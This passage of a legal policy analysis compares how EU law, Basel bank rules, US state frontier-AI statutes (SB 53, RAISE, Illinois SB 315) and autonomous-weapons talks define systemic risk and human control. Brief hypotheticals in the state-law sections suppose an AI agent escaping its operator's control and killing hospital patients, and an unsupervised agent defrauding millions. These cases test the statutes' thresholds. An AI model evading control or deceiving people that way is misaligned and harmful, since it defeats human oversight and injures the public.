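| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system 1.2%, liabilities within it 1.8%, securities outstanding 1.5% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Custody 12%, payments 9%, underwriting 1.5%, trading volume 1.5% | 750, capped at 500 |
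| Complexity | Derivatives 0.6%, hard-to-value assets 0.9%, securities for trading or sale 1.2% | 90 |

Custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume, so the uncapped substitutability score is (2 × 1,200 + 2 × 900 + 150 + 150) ÷ 6 = 750. The Committee caps this category at 500 because it found in 2013 that the category was affecting such specialised banks more than it had intended. The bank's overall score is therefore:

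(150 + 180 + 150 + 500 + 90) ÷ 5 = 214

The bank's score of 214 is above the cut-off of 130, so it counts as globally systemically important and must be able to absorb larger losses. How much larger depends on its "bucket", a band 100 points wide. The bank is in the lowest bucket, but without the cap it would have scored 264 and been in the next one up. With an ordinary bank's substitutability score of 50, its total would have been 124, below the cut-off. It is on the list because other banks could not easily take over its work, even though it has only 1.5% of the sample's exposures.

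Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the formula's cut-off. The Committee expects this to be rare and wants supervisors to document their reasons.

Since each score is a share, a bank's score can fall just because other banks have grown. This resembles the AI Act's moving target problem, but a relative measure makes more sense in banking. A smaller share usually means the system depends on the bank less, but an AI model that has fallen behind the frontier may have as many customers relying on it as before.

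### What an AI regulator could measure

The Basel method depends on banks reporting a lot of data. With its latest assessment, the Basel Committee (2025) published the totals for each indicator, the figures for each bank in the sample and the cut-off scores, so outsiders can see how a bank got its result. Nothing comparable seems to exist for AI companies.

Size and cross-border activity would be the easiest indicators to copy. A provider knows roughly how many people use its model, how much text the model processes and which countries its paying customers are in. Annex XIII of the AI Act already includes criteria about users, so the Commission would mainly have to collect the figures in a consistent form.

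Substitutability has an obvious counterpart in AI, but there is little data on it. If a provider suddenly withdrew its model, a hospital that had built it into its records system might not know how long switching to another would take until it tried. The Basel indicators for complexity, such as the volume of derivatives, have no direct equivalent for AI. But the Committee includes them because a complex bank takes more time and money to wind up, and a regulator could similarly ask how hard it would be to remove a faulty model from every product that contains it. A company several steps down the value chain may not know whose model it is using.

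Interconnectedness in AI could mean that products rely on the same models, or that the models themselves are similar. A register of which products rely on which models would cover the first, and would resemble the Basel data on debts between banks. Kaufman and Scott's evidence suggests also measuring the second, and some data already exist because leaderboards test many models on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used these records to find out whether models make the same mistakes. The paper notes that such comparisons have been surprisingly rare, even though they need no new testing.

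### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered the same 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to an average of about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

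Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. A customer who buys from two leading suppliers as a precaution may therefore get less protection than she expects. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

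Chance is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two good students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The newest models in their hiring experiment date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

This overlap in errors affects the evidence a regulator receives, because developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If a provider relies on such a judge to show that its product is safe, the report will miss the errors the two models share.

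Kim and colleagues studied how correlated errors might affect a labour market by having 20 models rank real CVs against real job descriptions. In their simulation, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a variety of models, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. Using a variety of models therefore left out fewer people than using one model, but many more than independent decisions would have. Some of the people left out may have been unsuited to the job.

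These figures also don't account for firms making another offer to fill a post when their first choice goes elsewhere. Kim and colleagues ran a further simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each hiring one person. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them. Using one model also reduced the advantage of applying to every firm. Applicants who did so were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to just one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

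Firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection. Kim and colleagues therefore have good evidence of correlation, but they have not shown that it would cause a breakdown. A regulator cannot tell from a leaderboard whether shared errors will hurt people, because that depends on how the rest of the system responds.

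### The Digital Services Act's list

The drafters of the Digital Services Act needed none of this data. A platform or search engine with 45 million monthly users in the Union is covered, and Article 34 names four categories of systemic risk that it has to assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

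The law contains no general definition of systemic risk. Palumbo (2026) explains in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the law's list of risks is open-ended, so other risks may count in a particular case. Recital 80 refers to "rapid and wide" spread, which suggests what makes a risk systemic. Companies must also consider how the design of their services contributes to these risks, particularly the recommender systems that determine what each user sees.

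An open list can cover dangers that nobody foresaw in 2022. Hacker and colleagues report a common criticism that it also leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and to bargaining between regulators and the platforms. The platforms also have some discretion over how they respond to the risks they find. Palumbo sees no sign that they must mitigate every one, although the Commission supervises their choices.

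Palumbo thinks the AI Act's concept is closer to this one than it looks. The last item in the Act's list of protected interests, "society as a whole", is broad enough to admit almost anything, so the list is less closed than it seems. The phrase "Union market" may also make little difference, since both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Palumbo sees one important contrast, which is that an AI provider with few customers can still create systemic risk through its model's capabilities. The comparison is convincing about which interests the laws protect, but less so about which risks count, since only the AI Act requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities.

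Both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act can apply when a large platform builds a model into its service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the platform rules do not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the company studies the model and the platform together. A false answer that might mislead one chatbot user may mislead millions if a search engine displays it above the results, and testing the model alone would not reveal that wider reach.

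The Digital Services Act therefore deals with connections among the users of one service. Its threshold does not measure whether several services depend on the same supplier or would fail in the same way.

### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues want a concept that covers those links too. They drew four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of the system. The harm may also be collective, exceeding the sum of the individual injuries, as when so many documents are false that courts stop trusting written evidence. The third criterion is that the harm may be irreversible. The last is complexity, which lets a failure cascade through connected parts in ways that nobody can fully predict.

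They also distinguish four levels at which AI could create such a risk:

- **A single model.** Hundreds of applications use one model, so its biases turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models.** Different institutions use models with similar training data or architectures, and these fail together. In a financial market they might all sell at the same moment.
- **A model and a platform.** A platform spreads what a model produces, as X did with the sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent.
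- **A model and an institution.** Police use software that has learned from biased records to decide where to send officers, and so entrench the bias.

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk best fit the case of a single model, and the Digital Services Act fits the case of a model on a platform. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover some uses by institutions once those rules apply. Neither law clearly covers several models failing together, although this case most resembles banks with similar loans.

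### Three test cases

Hacker and colleagues apply the two laws and their own framework to three problems, starting with discrimination at scale. The Digital Services Act clearly covers it, because Article 34 mentions the right to non-discrimination. Whether the AI Act covers it is harder to decide, since the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models and the evidence is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

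That conclusion is open to doubt. The AI Act mentions reach separately from capability, and wide use is a matter of reach. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk that is roughly the same in older and newer models does not count as systemic, however many people it affects. Their own framework avoids this problem. It counts bias as systemic when it is repeated over millions of decisions rather than confined to a single answer, because the repetition shuts whole groups out of jobs and credit and a later software update cannot undo that exclusion.

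The laws differ most clearly over hallucinations. Under the Digital Services Act, hallucinations count as a systemic risk if they appear on a very large platform or search engine and damage, for example, elections or a person's reputation, but those of a chatbot outside these services are not covered. They hardly fit the AI Act's definition, which requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, because better models generally hallucinate less. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4, both now old models. Hallucinations might still qualify on the argument that newer models state falsehoods more persuasively, so people act on them more often, but Hacker and colleagues call this "a narrow road".

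Under their framework, hallucinations are usually systemic because they can degrade the information that a whole society relies on. ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder, which seriously wronged him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call such errors systemic if they remained rare.

Environmental damage arguably counts as a systemic risk under all three definitions. The Digital Services Act does not name it, but the Act covers public health and fundamental rights, which pollution and climate change affect. For the AI Act, Hacker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, especially "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. A company could reply that electricity consumption comes from running a model and has little to do with its capabilities. Environmental damage fits the framework because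 it is large, collective and very hard to reverse.

The environmental case also exposes a weakness in the framework. A data centre's emissions would do the same damage even if no other company were connected to it. Hacker and colleagues do find a feedback loop, in which a hotter planet needs more cooling and so more energy, but the harm is mostly the sum of separate emissions. If it still counts as systemic, the concept covers very large harms in general and no longer requires connection.

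The criteria also have no thresholds, so an AI company could not work out how much irreversibility is too much, whereas a bank can calculate that it is 84 points over its threshold. For now, the framework is more useful to a company deciding what to look for than to a judge deciding whether the company broke the law.

### Who would owe the duty

Suppose 20 employers buy screening tools from different reputable suppliers, and all the tools reject the same qualified applicant. Each employer was entitled to turn her down for its one job, and each supplier can show that its tool is accurate. In Bovens's account, accountability requires an actor who can be made to explain its conduct, but no single employer or supplier made the decision that kept her out of work.

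The problem is easier at the other levels, where a provider can answer for a single model, a platform for what it spreads, and a police force for the software it chooses. It is hardest when harm comes from the choices of many firms. This is also where treating systemic risk as the breakdown of a connected system adds most to the AI Act.

Hacker and colleagues offer a partial reply by proposing to define systemic risk separately from which firms have duties. Lawmakers could then adopt a broad concept that recognises the systemic risks modest models create, but bind only some of the providers who contribute to them, for example by setting a benchmark score or a release date.

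It doesn't settle what a covered firm should do about a risk that it creates only in combination with its competitors. A supplier could make its screening tool less like the others, but that might also make the tool less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers did best with the latest models, so an employer who chose an unusual one for variety might make worse hires. As in Schwarcz's commons, each firm bears the burden of a precaution that mostly benefits others.

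In financial regulation, the Basel Committee's method puts duties on particular banks according to their share of the system. The European Systemic Risk Board, a public body, has a duty to watch the system as a whole, including for dangers that no single bank is responsible for. It ranks systemic risks, issues warnings and recommendations, checks whether anybody acts on them and develops a shared set of indicators. It can publish a warning if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour, but its tasks do not include fining banks.

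Even in finance, duties on individual firms tend to get most of the attention. In *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2018) complained that the rules adopted after the 2008 crisis were "unduly entity-based" and largely ignored markets. He thought some of them were punitive and reflected a human urge to blame somebody.

The AI Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may fall under the rules, a narrower job than the Board's. If lawmakers gave some body the wider job, the duties on companies could be fairly modest. Providers might have to report which products depend on their models and hand over their test answers, so that officials could compare errors across companies. Existing audits may not produce this information. An auditor who examined the 20 screening tools one at a time could approve them all without learning that they reject the same people.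 Kim and colleagues mention a New York City law that makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, but found little research on correlations across models or on firms that share an algorithm.

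## Fixed counts of deaths and damage in US state laws

Three American states have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, that address "catastrophic risk" and avoid the word "systemic". They define catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the value of the property damaged. A regulator does not have to show that the harm spread from one part of a system to another. A radiological bomb in one building could be enough if an AI model helped somebody make it and the casualties were high.

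### The definition in SB 53

The California Legislature passed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must arise from "a single incident". The activities include storing a model and using it internally, so a company can create a catastrophic risk with a model it has never released.

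The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

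These pathways roughly match three of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. California left out the fourth, harmful manipulation.

The second pathway depends on whether human oversight was "meaningful", a word that SB 53 does not define. Suppose a criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, and 60 people die. Because he supervised the model closely, the attack may fall outside this pathway. If he had given it one instruction and left it to run unsupervised, the attack would probably fall inside. Lawmakers presumably meant oversight by somebody responsible, but that condition is not in the text.

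SB 53 excludes some risks, including those from the lawful activity of the federal government and from information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere. A fall in share price does not count as property damage. If a cyberattack destroys $10 million of data and the victim's shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $10 million counts.

### Who has to comply

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 405-billion-parameter model that easily passes the EU's threshold would need about 41 trillion training tokens, instead of 15.6 trillion, to reach California's. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute, which should exclude a small firm that adjusts a downloaded model.

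Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford, because a new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything, and it would not count as large.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, and they may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause covers only large developers. In Bovens's terms, a smaller developer must explain itself to a forum that has little power to impose consequences.

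SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The review does not include the casualty and damage figures. SB 53 does not adjust the $1 billion damage threshold for inflation, so the threshold will slowly fall in real terms.

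### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act (final version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) both repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core regulatory template.

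| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Same | Same |
| Covered developers | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | As in California, but without whistleblower protections; file a disclosure statement every two years | As in California; file a disclosure statement every year; pay for an annual independent audit |
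| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

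Older summaries of these laws often give different figures, because lawmakers changed them during negotiations. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the casualty threshold as more than 100 people. California later cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million and classified developers as "large" by their compute instead of their revenue.

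Congress may still override parts of all three laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, also covers developers above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

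### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

A developer cannot test directly whether a model will cause 51 deaths, so someone has to decide which capabilities might lead to that many. The three states leave most of that decision to the developer. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the "thresholds" at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover safeguards, cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the decision to release a model. None of the laws sets the thresholds or specifies how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

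OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

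These levels describe what a model can do, so someone still has to estimate whether a model at a given level could contribute to 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Two companies with equally capable models could set different thresholds and both comply with the law.

It is reasonable to argue for leaving this to the companies, because they know their models best and a test of hacking ability written into a statute would probably be out of date within a year. A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to comply with its own published framework, but this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company can change its framework too, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

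According to a legal alert from Akerman, neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois uses an annual audit for this. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must examine the developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework's thresholds are low enough.

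A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would address that by requiring the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, with the aim of preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The state would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, because the count of deaths does not define it.

### What the numbers settle

Fixed figures make parts of a legal dispute much easier. If 60 people are dead, a judge can find that the harm was large enough without a theory of systems or a view on whether the effect on the "Union market" was significant. A developer also knows what scale of disaster to plan against. Its staff can start from an attack that kills 51 people, work back through the steps an attacker would need, and test whether the model helps with any of them. They can use the same analysis in all three states.

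The figures also stay the same when the technology changes. A risk that older models also pose still counts under the state laws, though it may not under the EU's definition. The laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a chemistry textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a competitor's chatbot.

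However, courts may rarely have to count deaths, because none of the three laws makes causing a catastrophe a violation. Large developers can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework, and in Illinois also for skipping the audit. A company that lies about its tests therefore breaks the law even if nobody is hurt, and a company might break none of these rules even if its model contributes to 60 deaths.

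Courts will therefore often have to apply the figures to a forecast. If a company told the public that its model posed no catastrophic risk, the Attorney General might have to show that more than 50 casualties were foreseeable at the time, which is much harder than counting them afterwards. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

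### Forty deaths and ten million small losses

Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model escapes its operator's control and disables the computers at several hospitals, and 40 patients die. The incident fits the third pathway, but the harm is below the threshold. Another 11 serious injuries would bring it over, since deaths and serious injuries count together. None of the laws defines a serious injury, so the outcome could depend on whether a patient whose operation came three days late was seriously injured. If the agent had killed 30 patients in Chicago on Monday and 30 in Denver on Thursday, a court would also have to decide whether this was one incident or two.

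The definition of catastrophic risk covers what could foreseeably have happened, so a failure that killed forty people could still have posed one. If the same failure on a busier night could have killed 80, the developer may well have faced a catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report the hospital deaths either way, because the reporting rules cover any death caused by loss of control of a frontier model. The threshold is therefore less harsh than it first appears, mostly because other parts of the law do not depend on it.

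Suppose an unsupervised agent poses as a bank and tricks ten million people into sending it $110 each. Each loss is small, but the total is $1.1 billion, which is above the threshold. At $90 each, the total would be $900 million, which is below the threshold. The agent's conduct would be theft by false pretence, which the second pathway covers. The laws count intangible property as well as physical objects.

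The developer's lawyers would probably argue that this was ten million separate thefts, not a single incident. That argument would be weak if the agent sent all the messages in one weekend, but stronger if the scheme ran for eight months and the agent changed its story several times. The laws do not define "incident" on its own, and a court that adopted the narrow meaning would exclude most harms made up of many small losses.

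The losses could also come from a legal product. If a shopping assistant steered ten million customers towards worse deals and each overpaid by $110, the total would again be $1.1 billion. But if the assistant committed no crime and stayed under its operator's control, none of the three pathways would apply and the loss would not count, whatever its size. Discrimination by hiring software is outside the definition for the same reason.

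Many people would consider the 40 deaths worse than the bank fraud, yet only the fraud clearly exceeds a threshold in the law. Any fixed threshold produces some results like this. Lawmakers can reasonably reply that they had to draw the line somewhere, and that ordinary fraud and consumer law still apply because all three statutes leave other legal duties in place. But by relying on those other laws, they concede that catastrophic risk covers only part of what people mean by harm to society.

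### Causation and foreseeability

Even when a harm clearly exceeds the threshold, a court may have to decide whether the model "materially" contributed to it. Suppose a group that includes a trained chemist asks a model for help with a nerve agent. The model corrects one mistake, which the chemist would probably have found within a month, and the group's attack kills 200 people. The developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The Attorney General could answer that without the model the attack would have been delayed, and the police might have found the group in the meantime.

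None of the laws defines "materially contribute". They exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", but this only repeats the test. Lawmakers had considered stricter wording. A 2025 Illinois bill covered only the risk that a developer's activities "will result in" the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The nerve agent case would be harder to cover under either wording. The phrase that all three states adopted covers more cases but leaves more for courts to decide.

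Nuclear law is stricter about harm caused by other people. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for what third parties do if it failed to put adequate security in place, and argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their models. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. A developer in the nerve agent case would certainly make that argument, though it might not succeed.

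The risk must also have been foreseeable and "material", but the laws set a numerical threshold only for the severity of the harm, not for its likelihood. Suppose a company's own experts estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that a model will contribute to an attack with more than 50 casualties. One lawyer could call that risk negligible, while another could point out that if such an attack killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be five deaths a year.

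What a company can foresee also depends on how hard it looks for risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI company might similarly avoid a test because it would have to act on a bad result. The company's framework must describe how it assesses risks, which limits this somewhat, but the company chooses the tests.

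If people die, their families will probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law, since neither New York's nor Illinois's statute gives individuals a right to sue over violations. Industry custom may influence what a court expects of a careful developer, but it is not decisive. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver, as was common at the time. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the tugboat's owner at fault. Similarly, an AI company that skipped an inexpensive safety test could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors had skipped it too.

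## Human control over autonomous weapons

Under the three state laws, a court may have to decide whether human oversight of a cyberattack was "meaningful" without a definition of the word. Diplomats have argued about the same word for over a decade and have worked out in some detail what an army might have to do to control a weapon that picks its own targets. They still disagree about whether human control is a separate legal requirement or only one way of complying with the law of armed conflict.

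### Three elements from 2013

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The organisation set out three requirements for such control. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for treating an object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

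The positive action is the hardest element to apply because it depends on when an attack begins. A soldier who fires a shell at a tank starts the attack when he fires. If he launches a weapon that spends two hours looking for tanks, the attack may start when he launches it or when it dives. If it starts at launch, almost every autonomous weapon meets the requirement, since somebody switched it on, but if it starts at the dive, none does. Much of the later argument has been about what people must know and be able to do between the launch and the dive.

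Campaigners often explain accountability in terms of control. Stop Killer Robots told negotiators in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is only possible if there is meaningful human control over the weapon. This avoids the circularity in Moyes and Roff's list, which made accountability part of control. But control then has to be defined without accountability, and supporters of a treaty have tried to do this.

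### The case for binding limits

The practical worry is that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. This is because the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a set of target characteristics, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and many governments want a treaty to limit that uncertainty. It would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) describes this two-tier approach as widely supported. The ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The restrictions would limit what the other weapons may attack, for how long, over what area and on what scale.

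The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, because it might attack civilians, or fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces or criminals could use such weapons if armies develop them.

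The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how or where somebody uses them, and that can change after launch. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus could be taking children to school again by the time a weapon finds it. Because a warship's military nature does not change in this way, the rule would remove many of the cases in which a target is lawful at launch but not when the weapon strikes. It would not prevent all deaths, since warships have crews.

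In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September talks, the ICRC's representative explained that people have to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC does not ask for somebody to watch the weapon constantly, which is how opponents sometimes describe human control. It regards the need to control effects as a consequence of existing law, which already requires the users of any weapon to anticipate, direct and limit what it does.

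The proposed limits also have some precedent. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's expert group affirmed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations. Since the group works by consensus, no participating government blocked that conclusion. Governments mostly disagree about whether to make such limits law.

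### The case for existing law

The United States, Russia and Turkey hold that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, but their positions in the talks differ. The United States has mainly objected to the terminology. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the United States argued that the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was new and that humanitarian law did not require it. The United States also argued that states interpreted such phrases differently, so making them a single standard would create more room for disagreement. It preferred to spell out existing duties and specific measures to fulfil them.

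American policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level because what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The 2023 version requires designers to make a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, stop or request further input from the operator. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the department develops and fields them. The policy contains some of the limits that treaty supporters want, but the department both writes and applies it.

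Russia accepts that human control matters for compliance with the law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate said that states should choose the forms of control for themselves. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. An outside body would have very little to check under this position, because a government could describe almost any procedure as its chosen form of control.

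The argument from context is strongest for defensive weapons. In September Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system facing missiles that arrive within seconds. A person could not think fast enough to intervene meaningfully, so a rule requiring such intervention would make the system useless. Context also matters in attacks. A weapon that searches empty desert for two hours may endanger fewer people than one that searches a market for five minutes, but a single time limit could prohibit only the desert search.

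Treaty supporters can accept both examples and still want binding rules, because a treaty could require limits suited to the circumstances without setting one figure for every weapon. The negotiators' draft did roughly this. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described another argument for new rules in a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint. Humanitarian law places its obligations on states and individuals, and some governments think this leaves gaps in accountability when a machine identifies and selects the target.

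### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a "rolling text", which its chair revised during the talks. The 18 December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), set out provisional agreement, with no part final until the whole text was agreed.

Under the draft, a weapon that chose its own targets counted as autonomous even if a person had set the targets' parameters in advance. The draft prohibited autonomous weapons that were inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering or otherwise could not comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects could not be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". IHL already bans indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so these prohibitions added little for a government that obeyed it.

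The part on human control was more original. The draft stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states should ensure it through measures including these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
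- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify without human intervention, including by learning in real time
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

These measures go further than Article 36's three elements in describing the weapon itself. A separate part of the draft covered information, calling for realistic testing, training and interfaces that operators can understand. Another covered accountability, which it said nobody could transfer to machines. The draft did not require a positive human action for each strike, a requirement that would have ruled out the weapons it was meant to regulate.

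Some of the wording left governments a lot of room. The measures were introduced with "should", and none contained a number. The draft also accepted very different ways of complying with the fourth measure. A radio link would let an operator respond to events, for example by stopping a weapon when she sees a child, while a timer that destroys the weapon after two hours would only limit how long the danger lasts.

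*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes other objections that observers raised at a consultation in January. Some worried that the word "significantly" would let the system change its mission parameters in small ways by itself. Others objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Some also noted that it omitted previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. That language was back in the July draft, so the negotiators had to argue about it again.

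### Judgement, control and the ability to act

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States tried in the spring to replace the central phrase, "human judgement and control", with "good faith human judgement and care", and that many delegations rejected this as too weak. At the final session, which began on 31 August, in den Bosch suggested a compromise that reversed the original phrase to "control and human judgement".

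Israel supported removing "human" from "control" because it thought the old phrase suggested that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. The United Kingdom's delegate also supported the change, arguing that people make the legally important judgements and then carry them out through many kinds of control, only some of which involve a person. But Pakistan warned that the change could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to link "human" to both nouns.

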